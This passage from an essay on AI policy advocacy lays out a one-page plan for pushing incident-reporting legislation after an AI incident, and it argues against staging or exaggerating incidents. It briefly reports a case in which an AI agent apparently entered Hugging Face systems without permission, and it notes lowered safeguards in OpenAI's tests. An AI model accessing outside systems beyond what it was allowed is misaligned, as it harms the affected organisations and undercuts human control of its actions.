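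### A one-page plan

Imagine an analyst who has spent ten years on bank regulation at a Washington think tank and wants Congress to require AI companies to report serious incidents. Banks already report computer failures to regulators, so the analyst knows how such rules work. The whole plan fits on a page:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Congress requires frontier developers to report serious incidents by the end of 2027 |
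| Early trigger | A credible report that an AI agent has entered an outside system without permission |
| Full trigger | The developer or an independent investigator confirms AI's role |
| First call | A Senate Commerce Committee staffer who has already read the draft |
| Document ready | Two pages of bill text, a page on costs, and a smaller version that only requires companies to keep records |
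| After the early trigger | Check the facts and make the first call, but say nothing in public |
| After the full trigger | Send the draft the same day and offer a briefing within 72 hours |
| Limits | No claims beyond the evidence, no leaked customer data, no public statement without the employer's approval |
| Review date | March 5, 2027, and a week after any trigger |

The Hugging Face break-in is a test case for the plan. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it suspected an AI agent, which would have met the early trigger. OpenAI confirmed its models' role on July 21, and two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. An analyst following the plan would have had five days to prepare and two more to offer the sponsors a well-drafted reporting requirement. An analyst who began on July 21 would have had two days to do both.

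The plan would be useless after a pandemic or a wave of layoffs, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping it to a page. In the months before a trigger, the analyst could ask banks which reporting rules they find useful and which produce only paperwork. That work would improve the draft even if no window opened.

### Limits on using an incident

Nobody should cause an incident to open a window, or let one happen by withholding a warning. Elmore refuses even to hope for a disaster, and Shovelain and colleagues say they aren't calling on anyone to induce one. A staged incident would harm its victims and give opponents a good reason to doubt every real one. Researchers can still demonstrate a danger with the permission of the system's owner, as long as they limit the damage and say openly that it was a test.

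Exaggeration is a more common temptation. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argues that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible commentators on AI risk became the most prominent and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, which he thinks made a backlash inevitable. Amodei runs an AI company, so he has an interest in demands staying moderate, but Mengesha also warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards.

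Advocates should therefore put verification ahead of speed. If only one source supports a claim, they should name the source and explain what would confirm the claim. They should also mention facts that weaken their case, such as the lowered safeguards in OpenAI's tests, because opponents will raise those facts anyway and the same staffers will be listening after the next event.

Even when a window produces a law, haste can make it a bad one. After Mythos, the administration considered mandatory vetting of AI models, modeled on drug approval. University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* calls the instinct understandable but sees a larger problem in how the country protects its infrastructure. Vetting a new model does not fix the old software a hospital is still running. Another example of the risk of haste is the loyalty oath added at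 the last minute to the education law that followed Sputnik.

People can reasonably risk their own careers on an uncertain forecast, but a law based on one exposes everyone to the risk. Before using a window to pass a law, its supporters should ask whether they would still want it in calmer times and whether they would trust a government they dislike to run it. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit the damage if the supporters were wrong. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the law, but it would also let opponents end a good law by doing nothing.
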